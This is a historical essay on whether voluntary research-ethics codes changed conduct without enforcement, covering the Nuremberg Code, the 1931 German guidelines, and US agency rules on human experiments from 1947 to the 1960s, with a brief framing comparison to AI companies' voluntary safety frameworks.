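# Do voluntary ethics codes change conduct without enforcement? Medical research after Nuremberg and the safety commitments of AI companies

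## The Nuremberg Code and how to tell whether a code changes conduct

The Nuremberg Code is a list of ten principles for experiments on human beings. Three American judges issued it in August 1947, at the end of the trial of German doctors who had experimented on prisoners in concentration camps. Its first and best-known principle requires the subject's voluntary consent. The judges created no agency to apply the principles, and the US health department did not issue binding regulations for the research it funded until 1974.

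The period from 1947 to 1974 is a good test of whether voluntary codes change conduct when nobody enforces them, because American medical researchers then had several codes and few enforcement institutions. A voluntary code is a statement of principles that a profession, agency or company adopts without a law requiring it. An enforcement institution is a body outside the practitioner's control that can detect a breach and penalize it, such as a regulator, funder, licensing board or court. Historians also have better evidence about this period than about most. President Clinton released the report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) in 1995. Moreno (1997), who worked on the committee's staff, reports in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* that it had access to thousands of pages of formerly classified documents.

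The question has arisen again with frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, such companies have published their own safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a model has them. At first no law required these frameworks, and laws and outside inspectors have only recently begun to back them.

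### The Doctors' Trial

After the Second World War, the four main Allied powers jointly tried Germany's leading war criminals at Nuremberg. The United States then held twelve more trials there on its own. The first of these, the Doctors' Trial, opened on 9 December 1946 against 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians. Walter Beals, on leave as chief justice of the Washington State Supreme Court, presided. The trial lasted nine months and involved 85 witnesses and almost 1,500 documents, according to Washington Courts' *The Doctors' Trial*. Prosecutors charged the defendants with murder and torture in the name of medical science. The experiments at issue included tests of high altitude, extreme cold and seawater on inmates of the Dachau camp. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) reports sixteen convictions and seven acquittals. Seven of those convicted were hanged and nine were imprisoned.

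The Nuremberg doctors' murder trial produced a code of research ethics because of how the defence argued. The doctors' lawyers pointed out that other countries had also run dangerous experiments on prisoners, and they cited American malaria research. They also argued, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM), that no international law or even informal statement separated legal from illegal experiments.

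The prosecution's first witness on medical ethics was Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist and historian. Under cross-examination, he said the American malaria research on prisoners was also wrong, because they were in a forced situation and could not be volunteers. According to Shuster, this answer forced the prosecution to define when risky experiments are permissible and to find a physiologist who could speak for American science. It turned to Andrew Ivy of Illinois.

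### What the Code requires, and of whom

The judges set out the ten points in a part of their judgment headed "Permissible Medical Experiments". In paraphrase:

1. The subject's voluntary consent is absolutely essential.
2. The experiment should promise results that are good for society and that no other method can supply.
3. Animal experiments and knowledge of the disease should come first, and should give reason to think the results will justify the experiment.
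4. The experimenter should avoid all unnecessary physical and mental suffering and injury.
5. No experiment should go ahead if there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps where the experimenting physicians are subjects themselves.
6. The risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.
7. Preparations and facilities should protect the subject against even remote possibilities of injury, disability or death.
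8. Only scientifically qualified people should conduct the experiment, with the highest skill and care.
9. The subject should be free to end the experiment on reaching a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible.
10. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop at any stage on probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

The first point, by far the longest, sets the conditions for consent. The subject must have the legal capacity to consent. He must be able to choose freely, without force, fraud, deceit, duress or any subtler form of coercion. And he must know and understand enough to make what the judges called "an understanding and enlightened decision". The experimenter must therefore tell him beforehand the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, the method, all the inconveniences and hazards one could reasonably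 expect, and the possible effects on his health. Consent given freely and with this knowledge was later called informed consent. Read literally, the requirement of legal capacity rules out experiments on young children and many mentally ill people, even if someone else consents on their behalf.

"Each individual who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" has a personal duty to make sure of all this, and may not delegate it "with impunity". That phrase hints at a punishment, but the Code does not name anyone to impose it. It also does not provide for a committee to review the plan, a register of experiments or an office to receive complaints. The experimenter judges whether a problem is important enough to justify a risk (point 6), and point 10 openly relies on his good faith, skill and careful judgment.

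The only other person with any power to stop the work is the subject. Shuster regards this as the judges' great innovation, since it gave the subject as much authority as the researcher to end an experiment. But the wording covers only a subject who feels unable to go on. A subject also can't use the right to withdraw unless he knows he is in an experiment, so a researcher who ignores the first point, on consent, also makes the ninth useless.

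At Nuremberg, enforcement came from the criminal charges and the tribunal. The judges wrote that they were concerned with requirements that were legal in nature, or close enough to law to help them determine guilt and punishment. Their judgment, reprinted in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, found that in the camp experiments the ten principles were "much more frequently honored in their breach than in their observance", and that no subject in the record had consented. After the trial, no court was set up to enforce the principles. Fifty years later, according to Shuster, no nation had adopted the whole Code as law and no major medical association had adopted it as its ethical standard.

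*The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) argues, from a close study of the judgment, that the judges meant the Code to cover all human experimentation, including ordinary research at medical institutions, and not just the defendants' experiments. The general wording of the ten points supports this reading. If it is right, the judges laid down a rule for every researcher and left each researcher to apply it to himself.

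### Where the text came from

Much of the Code came from Ivy. During the war he had supervised human experiments on seawater and high altitude, which the Dachau doctors also studied. In May 1946 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for American doctors, appointed him its consultant to the prosecution. That September he gave the AMA and the prosecutors a 22-page report with three rules. Subjects must volunteer without coercion and be told of any hazards. The experiment must be based on animal research and promise results that society could not get otherwise. Only qualified people may conduct it, and they must avoid needless suffering and not proceed if there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury. ACHRE's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial* compares the texts and concludes that the judges took points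 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 almost word for word from Ivy, along with important elements of point 1.

On 11 December 1946, two days after the trial opened, the AMA's House of Delegates voted for a shorter version with three requirements for an experiment: the voluntary consent of the subject, earlier animal experiments to investigate the danger, and proper medical protection and management. This version left out Ivy's rule that volunteers must first be told of the hazards.

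The fuller language on consent owes more to Leo Alexander, a Viennese-born psychiatrist in the US Army who also advised the prosecution. In a memorandum of April 1947 he set out six conditions for permissible experiments. The first was that the subject be free from duress, and that the experimenter disclose enough, and the subject understand enough, to permit "an enlightened consent". The judges kept the idea and stated it more emphatically. They also added the subject's freedom to end the experiment, although Ivy had conceded in court that this might not always be possible, as when researchers had already infected a volunteer with malaria. People who were at the trial later credited different men with the Code. Shuster concludes that authorship was shared, which fits the documents best.

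The judges also repeated Ivy's claim that medical researchers already understood and followed these rules. The claim mattered because the defence maintained that nobody had established such standards before the trial, but the evidence for it was thin. Fritz Sauter, counsel for two of the defendants, asked Ivy whether any such instructions had existed in print in America before December 1946. Ivy answered, "No. They were understood only as a matter of common practice." He also agreed that the AMA had drawn up its principles as a result of his part in the trial. Moreno asks why the judges needed to formulate the principles at all if scientists already knew and accepted them.

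Herman Wigodsky, who had worked closely under Ivy, told ACHRE that Ivy's rules were "pretty much an expression of his personal philosophy about research" (*Nuremburg and Research with Patients*). The examples of consent that Ivy gave the court were real, but they came from experiments on healthy volunteers. None of the defendants was accused of exploiting patients, and the trial never forced Ivy to discuss research on them. In 1946, doctors did not commonly ask patients for consent, even for ordinary treatment. The judgment's statement about how researchers behaved before the Code therefore rests largely on the word of one witness, who was describing the part of medicine where consent was easiest to find.

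### The German rules of 1931

A German government circular contradicted the defence's claim that nobody had ever written down a standard. On 28 February 1931 the Reich Minister of the Interior had sent the governments of the German states fourteen guidelines on new treatments and scientific experiments. Ivy learned of the circular after finishing his report and brought it up twice on the witness stand. Both times the prosecutor, Alexander Hardy, moved on, and ACHRE could not establish why.

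The guidelines were more thorough than the Code. They covered new treatments as well as nontherapeutic research, meaning research not meant to benefit the person who undergoes it. Nontherapeutic research always required consent, and a doctor could try a new treatment without it only in an emergency. The guidelines forbade experiments on the dying, and any experiment that put a person under 18 in even the slightest danger. They condemned taking advantage of a patient's poverty to try out a new treatment. The physician in charge of the hospital had to do the work himself or take full responsibility for it. The guidelines also required a written record of the purpose, the method and the patient's consent, while the Code requires no records.

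The ministry also wanted doctors entering hospital service to sign the guidelines. But it set no penalties and assigned nobody to check compliance, as critics noticed at once. Benno Chajes, a Social Democratic member of the Prussian parliament, called for a law under which an objective scientific body would examine serious experiments before they started. This would have been prior approval, meaning that work may not begin until someone other than the person doing it agrees. The physician Friedrich Müller warned the Reich Health Council that such supervision would paralyse hospital doctors' enthusiasm for research and let other countries overtake Germany. The ministry issued the guidelines without requiring prior approval.

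Whether the 1931 guidelines had legal force is disputed. Roelcke (2017), in *The use and abuse of medical research ethics*, treats them as a reference point for ethical standards but not as legally binding. An editorial note to an English text of the Reich Minister of the Interior's *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931) describes them as in force until 1945, and Ivy called them a decree. These views may be closer than they seem, since a ministry can leave a circular in force for fourteen years without any doctor facing a penalty under it. A Prussian directive of 1900 had already required doctors to explain an experiment properly to its subject but threatened no punishment, as Reuland points out in *Menschenversuche in der Weimarer Republik*, a history of human experiments in Germany between 1919 and 1933.

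The guidelines did not prevent the crimes tried at Nuremberg. This is weaker evidence against written codes than it seems, because by the time of the camp experiments the Nazi government had got rid of the free press and the parliament in which critics had pressed for rules, and no code could have worked under those conditions. Julius Moses, the physician and Reichstag member who had campaigned hardest for the rules, died in the Theresienstadt camp in 1942. A smaller case from 1932, before the dictatorship, is probably better evidence about ordinary medicine. Edmund Randerath reported that he had injected Thorotrast, a contrast agent for X-rays, into dying patients. The guidelines forbade experiments on the dying, but other doctors did not protest.

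### Four outcomes, and the evidence for them

When people say that a code worked, they may mean that practitioners know the rule, that an organisation has adopted it in words, that researchers follow it, or that a government has written it into law. None of these guarantees another, and they can happen in any order.

The AMA formally adopted its principles, but most of its members probably never read them. In 1946 the association had 126,835 members, roughly 70 percent of American physicians, and all of them received its journal. The journal printed the three requirements in small type, among miscellaneous business in the minutes of a long meeting. ACHRE doubts that many members noticed them, apart from the unusually thorough and those who already cared about medical ethics.

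Paper adoption means accepting a code in words without changing practice. Showing it requires evidence about practice, and that is where most of the difficulty lies. Conduct that agrees with a rule does not prove that the rule had any effect. Wigodsky, who worked with Ivy in the late 1930s and early 1940s, remembered that the group explained to people what it was going to do and why. The AMA did not adopt its three requirements until the end of 1946, so the Code changed nothing in that laboratory. A government can also pass a law that researchers then ignore. For each rule, it therefore makes sense to ask who knew of it, who could stop work that broke it, and whether anybody acted differently as a result.

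The German guidelines show how easily the last answer can be wrong. *Biologische Heilkunst*, a natural-healing journal hostile to scientific medicine, collected reports from the medical press of objectionable experiments on people. It listed 37 in 1927, 193 in 1928 and 155 in 1930. In 1931, the year of the final guidelines, it listed 21. The drop appears to show that a code without penalties worked extremely well.

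But one contributor, a Dr Jungmann, found the great majority of these cases, and he may simply have lost interest. Reuland argues that Moses had earlier made the opposite mistake, taking a growing count of exposed experiments for a growing number of experiments. Exposed cases are not a random sample, because somebody had to notice them and think them shocking enough to publish. They can make ordinary practice look worse than it was, and they can also miss whole kinds of abuse that shocked nobody at the time. Good conduct is even harder to count, because an experiment that a researcher decided against when he could not get honest consent leaves no publication.

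Reuland found no reliable source for how many experiments German doctors performed in these years, or what share were objectionable. Among the 300 published accounts he studied, only a few mention consent and almost none mention any explanation to the patient. This is about as good a picture of practice before a code as we are likely to get, but it is indirect, since a doctor might have asked for consent and not thought it worth publishing. As evidence of practice in American hospitals before 1947, the judges at Nuremberg had Ivy's testimony.

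Finally, the effect of a code is hard to isolate because codes are seldom the only pressure on researchers. In the spring of 1930, while the German guidelines were still in draft, 77 infants in Lübeck died of tuberculosis after a hospital laboratory gave out contaminated vaccine. The doctors' criminal trial opened in October 1931, and the court sent the hospital's director to prison for two years. Moses was meanwhile attacking individual researchers by name in the newspapers. A doctor who gave up a risky experiment in 1931 might have been obeying the guidelines, but he might as easily have feared prosecution or bad publicity. Scandals, lawsuits and new rules also occurred together in the United States after 1947.

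The question can still be answered, but some evidence should count for much more than the rest. The most useful evidence is a decision that visibly changed because of a rule. For example, an official may have refused permission and cited the rule, someone may have stopped a study, or researchers may have redesigned a plan so that they could tell subjects the truth. It also helps to compare two places where the same principle applied but only one had a body with the power to withhold money or approval. Stricter wording is evidence only of what an organisation was willing to put on paper.

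## Rules inside US government agencies, 1947 to 1975

Between 1947 and 1953, three US government agencies wrote rules for experiments on people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the wartime atomic bomb programme, set out consent requirements in two letters. The Department of Defense adopted the Nuremberg Code almost word for word. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, wrote a rule on committee review for its new research hospital, the Clinical Center in Bethesda, Maryland.

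All three agencies accepted that subjects should agree to take part, but they differed in how many researchers heard of the rule, which subjects it covered and whether anyone could refuse permission for a study. Comparing them is the closest this period comes to a natural experiment, though a rough one, because the agencies did different kinds of research and kept uneven records. ACHRE's *Findings 1-7* put the number of government-sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974 at several thousand, so the well-documented cases are a small share of the total.

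### The plutonium injections and the AEC's letters

When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened on 1 January 1947, it inherited the results of a secret wartime experiment. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how it spreads through the body and how the body excretes it. The results were meant to help set safe limits for laboratory workers, and nobody expected the injections to help the patients.

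In February 1947 an AEC declassification officer read a report on two of these patients and advised against releasing it. The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but found no statement that they had and warned of "a devastating lawsuit". ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* concludes that the agency kept the reports secret because of concerns about publicity and legal liability, and evidently not for national security.

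Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, then set terms for future work. His letter of 30 April 1947 to Stafford Warren at the University of California at Los Angeles required an expectation that the research might have a therapeutic effect. It also required at least two doctors to certify in writing that the patient was in an understanding state of mind, had received an explanation and was willing. A letter of 5 November to Robert Stone, also at the University of California, required a reasonable hope of improving the patient's condition and the patient's own informed consent in writing. On paper, this was stricter than the Nuremberg Code, which allows research that cannot benefit a consenting subject.

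The seventeen injections before the letters met neither condition. An eighteenth patient received plutonium in July 1947, less than three months after the April letter. The injection was not a treatment for him either, but his doctors noted in his chart that they had explained it was experimental and that he had agreed. The AEC could not find as full a record of consent for the earlier patients.

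The terms had their clearest effect on the officials who decided what to publish. The AEC would release a report on a secret human experiment only if the experiment had met the conditions on benefit and consent. According to a memorandum that ACHRE found, declassification staff in May 1947 were counting even routine checks on plant workers as human experiments. A full report on the plutonium work, finished in 1950, was not available to the public until 1971. Officials therefore applied the rule with some rigour, but in doing so they hid the breaches from anyone who might have complained.

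The letters had less apparent effect on researchers. In January 1951 Leslie Redman, an information officer at the AEC's Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to headquarters to ask about the policy on human experiments, which he believed was comparable to the AMA's rules. Moreno takes the inquiry as a strong sign that neither letter had circulated widely. Los Alamos, one of the agency's main laboratories, had gone more than three years without a clear copy of the rule. Shields Warren, who headed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, replied in March with conditions like those of November 1947, including written consent from the nearest responsible relative.

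Warren had not pushed for the rule himself. In 1948 the Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former soldiers, was considering whether patients who received radioactive materials should sign release slips, and Warren advised that they did not need to. ACHRE's *Local Oversight* reports that he thought ordinary medical responsibility covered the matter and that the slips would draw "undue and unwholesome attention".

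### What control over isotopes changed

The AEC also ran an approval system for the use of radioisotopes in people. Radioisotopes are radioactive forms of elements that doctors use to follow processes in the body or to treat disease. Researchers could not ignore the system because the AEC had a near monopoly on the isotopes that hospitals and universities wanted. A researcher first needed approval from an isotope committee at their own institution. The application then went to the AEC's Subcommittee on Human Applications, and a researcher who failed to persuade it did not get the isotope. The subcommittee had four members in 1948 and did most of its work by mail. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACMUI History*, it reviewed every application for human use in its early years.

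ACHRE's *The AEC Assumes Responsibility for Radioisotope Distribution* describes an application from a researcher who wanted to measure children's blood volume with phosphorus-32, at up to one microcurie per kilogram of body weight. Three of the four members approved it, and the AEC allocated the material. After the fourth member replied late, the members reconsidered, and three of the four voted to reject the application. They asked the researcher to explain why the study needed children and to keep the dose below half a microcurie per kilogram.

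The subcommittee could also stop shipments of radioactive material, a sanction that companies feared. A private firm, Tracerlab, used iodine-131 in a human study without proper review. The study harmed nobody, but the AEC warned that another such violation should end all shipments to the firm, which would have put it out of business. Tracerlab's president told his staff that he would dismiss anyone who repeated the violation.

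ACHRE found that the AEC does not seem to have passed the consent terms of the 1947 letters on to people applying for isotopes. By 1949 the subcommittee did require consent before researchers gave larger doses to very sick patients, but it did not explain how a dying patient would give it. At the Walter E. Fernald State School in Massachusetts, the subcommittee allowed researchers to give a ten-year-old with a fatal disease fifty times the dose of calcium-45 that it allowed for other subjects. The school's letter to parents had not mentioned radioactive tracers, and the researchers took parents' silence as approval. In 1956 an AEC guide limited experiments on healthy people to volunteers who had been told the purpose of the study and the effects of radiation.

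The local committees had the same priorities. ACHRE checked the records of the Veterans Administration, two universities and Massachusetts General Hospital, and found that all had set up committees as required. In 1955 the University of Michigan's committee reviewed a study that would have exposed volunteers to more than the permissible level of radiation, and suggested more sensitive counters so that the researchers could lower the dose. In 1953 the application form at Massachusetts General had no space for describing consent. But the committees could take on new duties. The Michigan committee told researchers to get signed releases from volunteers in one 1956 study, and by 1967 it required subjects to explain the experiment back to the interviewer.

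The AEC was slower to control its own laboratories. They ordered isotopes on a separate form that had no question about use in people, and in October 1949 the head of the isotopes division wrote to Los Alamos that staff had not uniformly followed the review procedure. In July 1950 Carroll Wilson abolished the separate form. The laboratories then used the same form as outside buyers, and their requests for human use went to the subcommittee.

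The AEC's control over the supply of isotopes changed doses and the choice of subjects, at least in the cases that survive in the files, and it created a working system of local review. It did little for consent until the agency began to ask about it. This comparison makes the isotope system look somewhat more effective than it was, because researchers already had reasons to avoid injuring people, and because a reviewer can read a dose off a form but cannot easily check what a doctor told a patient.

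### A refused experiment

The Pentagon's rule grew out of a plan for a nuclear-powered aircraft. In 1949 the project's medical advisers recommended exposing human volunteers to radiation to find out how much an air crew could tolerate. They argued that animals differed too much from one another to predict human reactions, that illness confused the results in patients, and that nobody had accurately measured the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The advisers accepted the AMA's three requirements of 1946, including voluntary consent. Stone, who had received the AEC's letter of November 1947, was among those who thought only human experiments could provide the information.

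Military committees endorsed the idea, withdrew the endorsement and took it up again. The Navy supported it. The Army wanted to start with more animal work, then move to one or two cancer patients who needed intense radiation anyway. The Air Force's surgeon general thought the question belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, and in August 1950 the Pentagon's director of medical services agreed.

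That gave the AEC's medical staff a large say, and they used it. At a meeting on 10 November 1950, Brigadier General James Cooney proposed irradiating 200 service volunteers at doses he presumed to be low and safe. Prisoners were another possible source of subjects, but Shields Warren, quoted by Moreno, replied that the country had only just finished "trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". The AEC's advisory board decided that human experiments were not justified, and early in 1951 the aircraft project stopped seeking approval for them.

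Warren opposed the study and gave Nuremberg as a reason, but this is only partial evidence that the Code had an effect. He cited the trial, not any of the Code's ten points, and the board also believed that animal experiments and clinical data would supply enough information.

The refusal protected healthy volunteers but turned military researchers' attention to cancer patients. The Air Force still wanted the data, and wrote that direct experiments would be best but that "top military authority" had forbidden them. From 1951 it paid the MD Anderson Hospital in Houston to record cancer patients' symptoms and test their coordination after radiation treatment. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997), the money did not pay for the radiation itself.

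### The Wilson memorandum

In 1952 fear of Soviet biological and chemical weapons revived the argument for human experiments. On 13 October Stephen Jackson, counsel to the Armed Forces Medical Policy Council, advised the council to adopt the Nuremberg principles in full because they "already had international juridical sanction". Moreno finds this advice striking because American courts later tended to let national security override the Code. Anna Rosenberg, the assistant secretary of defense for manpower, recommended that subjects consent in writing before at least one witness. Jackson also added a ban on using prisoners of war. His first draft still allowed ordinary convicts to serve as subjects, but he removed that provision, so the text neither allowed nor barred using them.

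The proposal had opponents inside the Pentagon, and officials held it back until the Eisenhower administration took office. The new secretary of defense, Charles E. Wilson, signed it on 26 February 1953. He was a former head of General Motors, not the Carroll Wilson of the AEC letters.

The Wilson memorandum repeated the Code with some changes, most of which made it stricter. It required a signed and witnessed consent document and the use of as few volunteers as possible. It dropped the Code's possible exception for deadly experiments in which the doctors were also subjects. Unlike the Code, it also required prior approval. Before each experiment, the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve both the experiment and the person in charge in writing, and inform the secretary of defense.

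The memorandum also authorised the three services to experiment on human subjects, which its opening paragraph described as the only feasible way to test defences against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. The Pentagon and the AEC had held back from any programme of human radiation experiments since the end of 1950. By adopting the Nuremberg Code in full, the Pentagon allowed itself to start experimenting.

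### Down the ranks

The memorandum was Top Secret and remained classified until 22 August 1975. Wilson addressed it to the three service secretaries and sent copies to only two other bodies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Research and Development Board. The next day Astrid Kraus, an administrator at the board, asked to copy it for five committees whose work it directly concerned, but Wilson's executive office refused.

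The services then handled the policy differently, and the Army passed it on most thoroughly. It had reached working researchers by 12 May 1953, when a biochemist in the Chemical Corps was writing about it. Robert Stevens, the secretary of the Army, approved an Army version on 20 May and asked whether the classification could be lowered so that more people could see it. But in March 1954 the Army's surgeon general described the policy as "a non-mandatory guide" for research under contract. This was a large gap in the policy, because universities and hospitals did much of the military's medical research on contract. When the Army later put Nuremberg language into its contracts, Harvard Medical School objected and the Army accepted a substitute.

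The Department of Defense found no document showing that the memorandum went below the secretary in the Navy. The Navy needed it least because it already had its own rules. In 1932 its secretary had approved a study of divers on condition that they were informed volunteers, and by 1943 all research on naval personnel required the secretary's approval. The Navy put this in writing in its medical manual in 1951. ACHRE cites a November 1964 request from the Naval Medical Research Institute for permission to use volunteers in a study of oxygen shortage and vision, so the practice lasted at least until then. An open rule with a named person to approve each study seems to have worked in the Navy, and the rule did not come from Nuremberg.

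The Air Force had forwarded the memorandum to six senior offices by 10 March 1953, and the records do not trace it further. The Air Force's 1952 research regulation did not mention consent, and no Air Force regulation required informed consent until October 1965. In 1962 the Army published an open regulation that extended the Wilson rules to all types of research except clinical research, for which it issued no regulation until 1973.

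### Soldiers, drugs and cancer patients

How an officer classified an activity could determine whether the memorandum applied and whether a soldier had a right to refuse. Commanders generally treated the troops who manoeuvred near atomic bomb tests as soldiers in training, and training did not require written consent. ACHRE concluded that some servicemen at the tests did take part in experiments, and that they typically ran no greater risk than the far larger number present for training or other duties. The staff of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which handled atomic matters for the military, knew by November 1953 that a policy on human subjects existed. The Department of Defense found no sign that anyone had formally sent them the policy or that they had carried it out.

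The Army's tests of LSD and other drugs are harder to excuse, because the memorandum clearly applied to them. It covered defence against chemical weapons, and the Chemical Corps had received it. In February 1958 James Stanley, an Army master sergeant, volunteered for what he understood to be a test of protective clothing and equipment. Researchers secretly gave him LSD four times that month. The Army could count him as a volunteer, but he had not agreed to take LSD. He learned that he had been given it in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study.

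That year the Army's inspector general investigated the programme after inquiries from several Senate committees. The investigation found that the Army had applied the Wilson policy inconsistently, that volunteers had not been given the full information the policy required, and that those in charge had been willing to weaken it. In a separate group of tests, interrogators used LSD on ten foreign intelligence agents and on an American suspected of stealing classified documents.

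Stanley sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four in *United States v. Stanley* (1987). It applied a doctrine from *Feres v. United States* (1950), under which members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. All four dissenting justices cited the Nuremberg Code, but the ruling left soldiers unable to enforce it in court.

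Civilians could sue, but only if they knew who was responsible. In January 1953, a few weeks before Wilson signed the memorandum, Harold Blauer died after a New York psychiatric institute injected him with a drug on the Army's behalf. His family settled with the state in 1955 for $18,000. According to ACHRE, the Army secretly paid half, and the institute never disclosed the Army's involvement.

From 1960 to 1971, the radiologist Eugene Saenger exposed about 90 cancer patients at the University of Cincinnati to whole- or partial-body radiation, and the Defense Department paid for research on the effects. Saenger maintained that the radiation was treatment. The American College of Radiology cleared him of unethical conduct, but critics continued to argue that he had served a military purpose without the patients' informed consent. The contract came from the successor to the Armed Forces Special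 Weapons Project. The Project apparently never formally received the memorandum, but even if it had, a doctor who regarded his work as cancer treatment could say that he was not experimenting on volunteers.

Accounts differ on what stopped the study. The encyclopedia article *Wilson Memorandum* credits a 1972 report by junior faculty. Martha Stephens, an English professor, helped write the report after persuading the medical school to release 600 pages of files. But the study had already come up at Senate hearings that Edward Kennedy held in 1971. Both explanations attribute the study's end to publicity rather than to the Pentagon's own rule.

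### The NIH Clinical Center

The Clinical Center's rule dates from 17 November 1953, nine months after the Wilson memorandum. The rule, set out in NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953), first gave the principal investigator primary responsibility. It did not require every project to go before a central group, and only an "unestablished, nonstandard or unusually hazardous procedure" needed group review before work began.

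For those procedures, each NIH institute had to have a committee or similar body. The committee examined whether the work was necessary and ethical and whether the staff could reduce the danger. It then advised the institute's director to approve the study, with or without changes, disapprove it, or send it to an expert committee of the hospital's medical board. The rule covered two kinds of hazard: harm to the subject's life or health, and harm to a patient's chance of recovery from withholding or delaying an established treatment.

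Every prospective patient was to receive an oral explanation of the research, including any potential danger, in terms he could understand. If a procedure departed from accepted practice, the doctor had to obtain the patient's voluntary agreement and note it in the chart. The patient had to sign only if there was an unusual hazard.

Later descriptions make the 1953 rule sound broader than it was. *Report on Charge III*, which Katz, Brown and colleagues wrote for a federal panel in 1973, states that no human research had taken place at the Clinical Center since 1953 without a committee's prior approval. But the 1953 rule treated healthy volunteers in the same way as patients and did not require review of every study on either group. According to the National Academies, NIH extended independent review and written consent to all its in-house research on healthy volunteers in 1954. Research on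 patients that used accepted procedures still did not need a committee's approval. The panel may have assumed that a later practice dated from 1953. In 1967 the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, ordered its own researchers to follow requirements similar to those it had just imposed on outside grantees. It would have had less reason to do so if committees were already reviewing every study at the Clinical Center.

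The rule's weak point was that an investigator who thought his procedure was normal did not have to refer it to anyone. NIH recognized the problem and warned that investigators still had to submit their plans even if a published report described the same technique being used elsewhere, but the investigator still made the first judgment. After 1954, that judgment was not left to investigators in studies of healthy volunteers. The rule does not show how often the committees rejected a study or made a researcher change one.

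### Who could refuse, and what they checked

Secrecy explains part of the Wilson memorandum's poor record. Committees that needed the memorandum could not get a copy, and subjects could not appeal to a rule they had never heard of. But secrecy does not explain the Army's drug tests, since the Chemical Corps had the policy within three months. The AEC letters reached few researchers because the agency sent them to individuals and apparently did not circulate them more widely.

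Prior approval was not enough either. The Wilson memorandum required approval from a service secretary, a more powerful official than anyone on the isotope subcommittee. But the secretary was responsible for preparing his service for chemical and atomic war, so he had a stake in the results. Researchers had to send him only the nature and purpose of the experiment and the name of the person in charge, not what they would tell the volunteers.

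The isotope subcommittee was not especially independent. One of its members, Joseph Hamilton, had reported on one of the plutonium injections. But it could enforce its rules because it saw the dose before the work began, and researchers could not go ahead without a material that only the AEC could supply. Researchers complied with the rules it checked, but for years it checked radiation safety and seldom consent.

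Patients who were research subjects had the least protection under all of these rules. The AEC's letters gave them strong rights that few researchers knew about. The Wilson memorandum was written for volunteers, the Army left clinical research out of its regulation until 1973, and NIH let its doctors decide whether a study on patients was unusual enough to need review. Each agency found it easier to limit experiments on healthy people than to interfere in how doctors treated their patients.

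## Hospital researchers and the codes, 1947 to 1964

Most American research on people took place in hospitals and medical schools, where few doctors could have heard of the Pentagon's secret debate over the Nuremberg Code. The Code and the AMA's three requirements of 1946 were both available to them, but outside the isotope programme, hardly anyone had the power to check whether they followed either. These doctors' conduct is harder to trace than an agency's policy, because a doctor who never asked a patient for consent had no reason to write that down.

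### What 22 doctors remembered

In October 1994 ACHRE staff began the Ethics Oral History Project, recording interviews with 22 senior physicians who had done clinical research and two men who had been NIH administrators in the 1950s. The physicians' fields included radiology, infectious disease, pharmacology, blood disorders and obstetrics. They had worked in universities, drug companies, and military and civilian government facilities. One of them, John Arnold, had started out during the war as an assistant in the malaria experiments at Stateville Prison in Illinois, which the defence cited at Nuremberg. In the 1970s he publicly changed his mind about using prisoners.

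The project counted as research on human subjects, so a review board at Pennsylvania State University had to approve it, and the doctors signed consent forms before they talked.

The interviewees were a small and unusual group. On the advice of expert consultants, the staff looked for leaders in their fields and people whose writings showed an interest in research ethics. ACHRE hoped that the pioneers of research ethics among them could also describe colleagues who had worried less about it. The interviewees were recalling events from up to fifty years earlier, and the project did not interview their patients. Preliminary findings were ready in January 1995, only about three months after the first interviews. That month Susan Lederer, the historian who led the project, told ACHRE that the interviews should be read as evidence alongside medical journals, newspapers and archives.

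The interviews probably err mostly toward overstating how often researchers asked for consent. By 1994 every researcher knew that he should have asked, so a doctor with a reputation for ethical sensitivity had some reason to remember asking. Admissions that researchers had experimented on patients without consent are therefore more believable than claims that they had always asked. However, doctors who had later campaigned for reform may have remembered the old days as worse than they were. A sample of 22 people is too small to estimate a percentage, but the interviews are good evidence of what leading researchers thought normal.

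### Healthy volunteers and patients

ACHRE's main conclusion was that researchers customarily asked healthy volunteers for consent but often did not ask patients. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) found little evidence of consent rules or practices for research on patients, whom doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used as subjects without their knowledge or agreement. Researchers did work to reduce physical risk, with substantial success, especially in radioisotope studies. The Atomic Energy Commission's isotope subcommittee likewise cut doses and seldom asked about consent.

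Several of the doctors said they had told their subjects something. Gail Javitt of the ACHRE staff reported that it was unclear whether this amounted to informed consent in the modern sense, and that in some cases it clearly did not. In ordinary treatment, some doctors thought it courteous to warn a patient that a procedure would hurt, but they did not expect to explain its benefits and the alternatives. A patient who was told nothing about an experiment therefore had no reason to find that odd. According to ACHRE, the AMA's Judicial Council did not specifically endorse informed consent in treatment until 1981.

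The exception was surgery, for which American hospitals were recording consent by the 1910s and 1920s. A register at New York University contains the marks that patients made in place of signatures. Hospitals seem to have kept these records to protect themselves against lawsuits, as a committee member suggested and Lederer agreed. Some of the first consent forms for research were hastily altered surgical forms.

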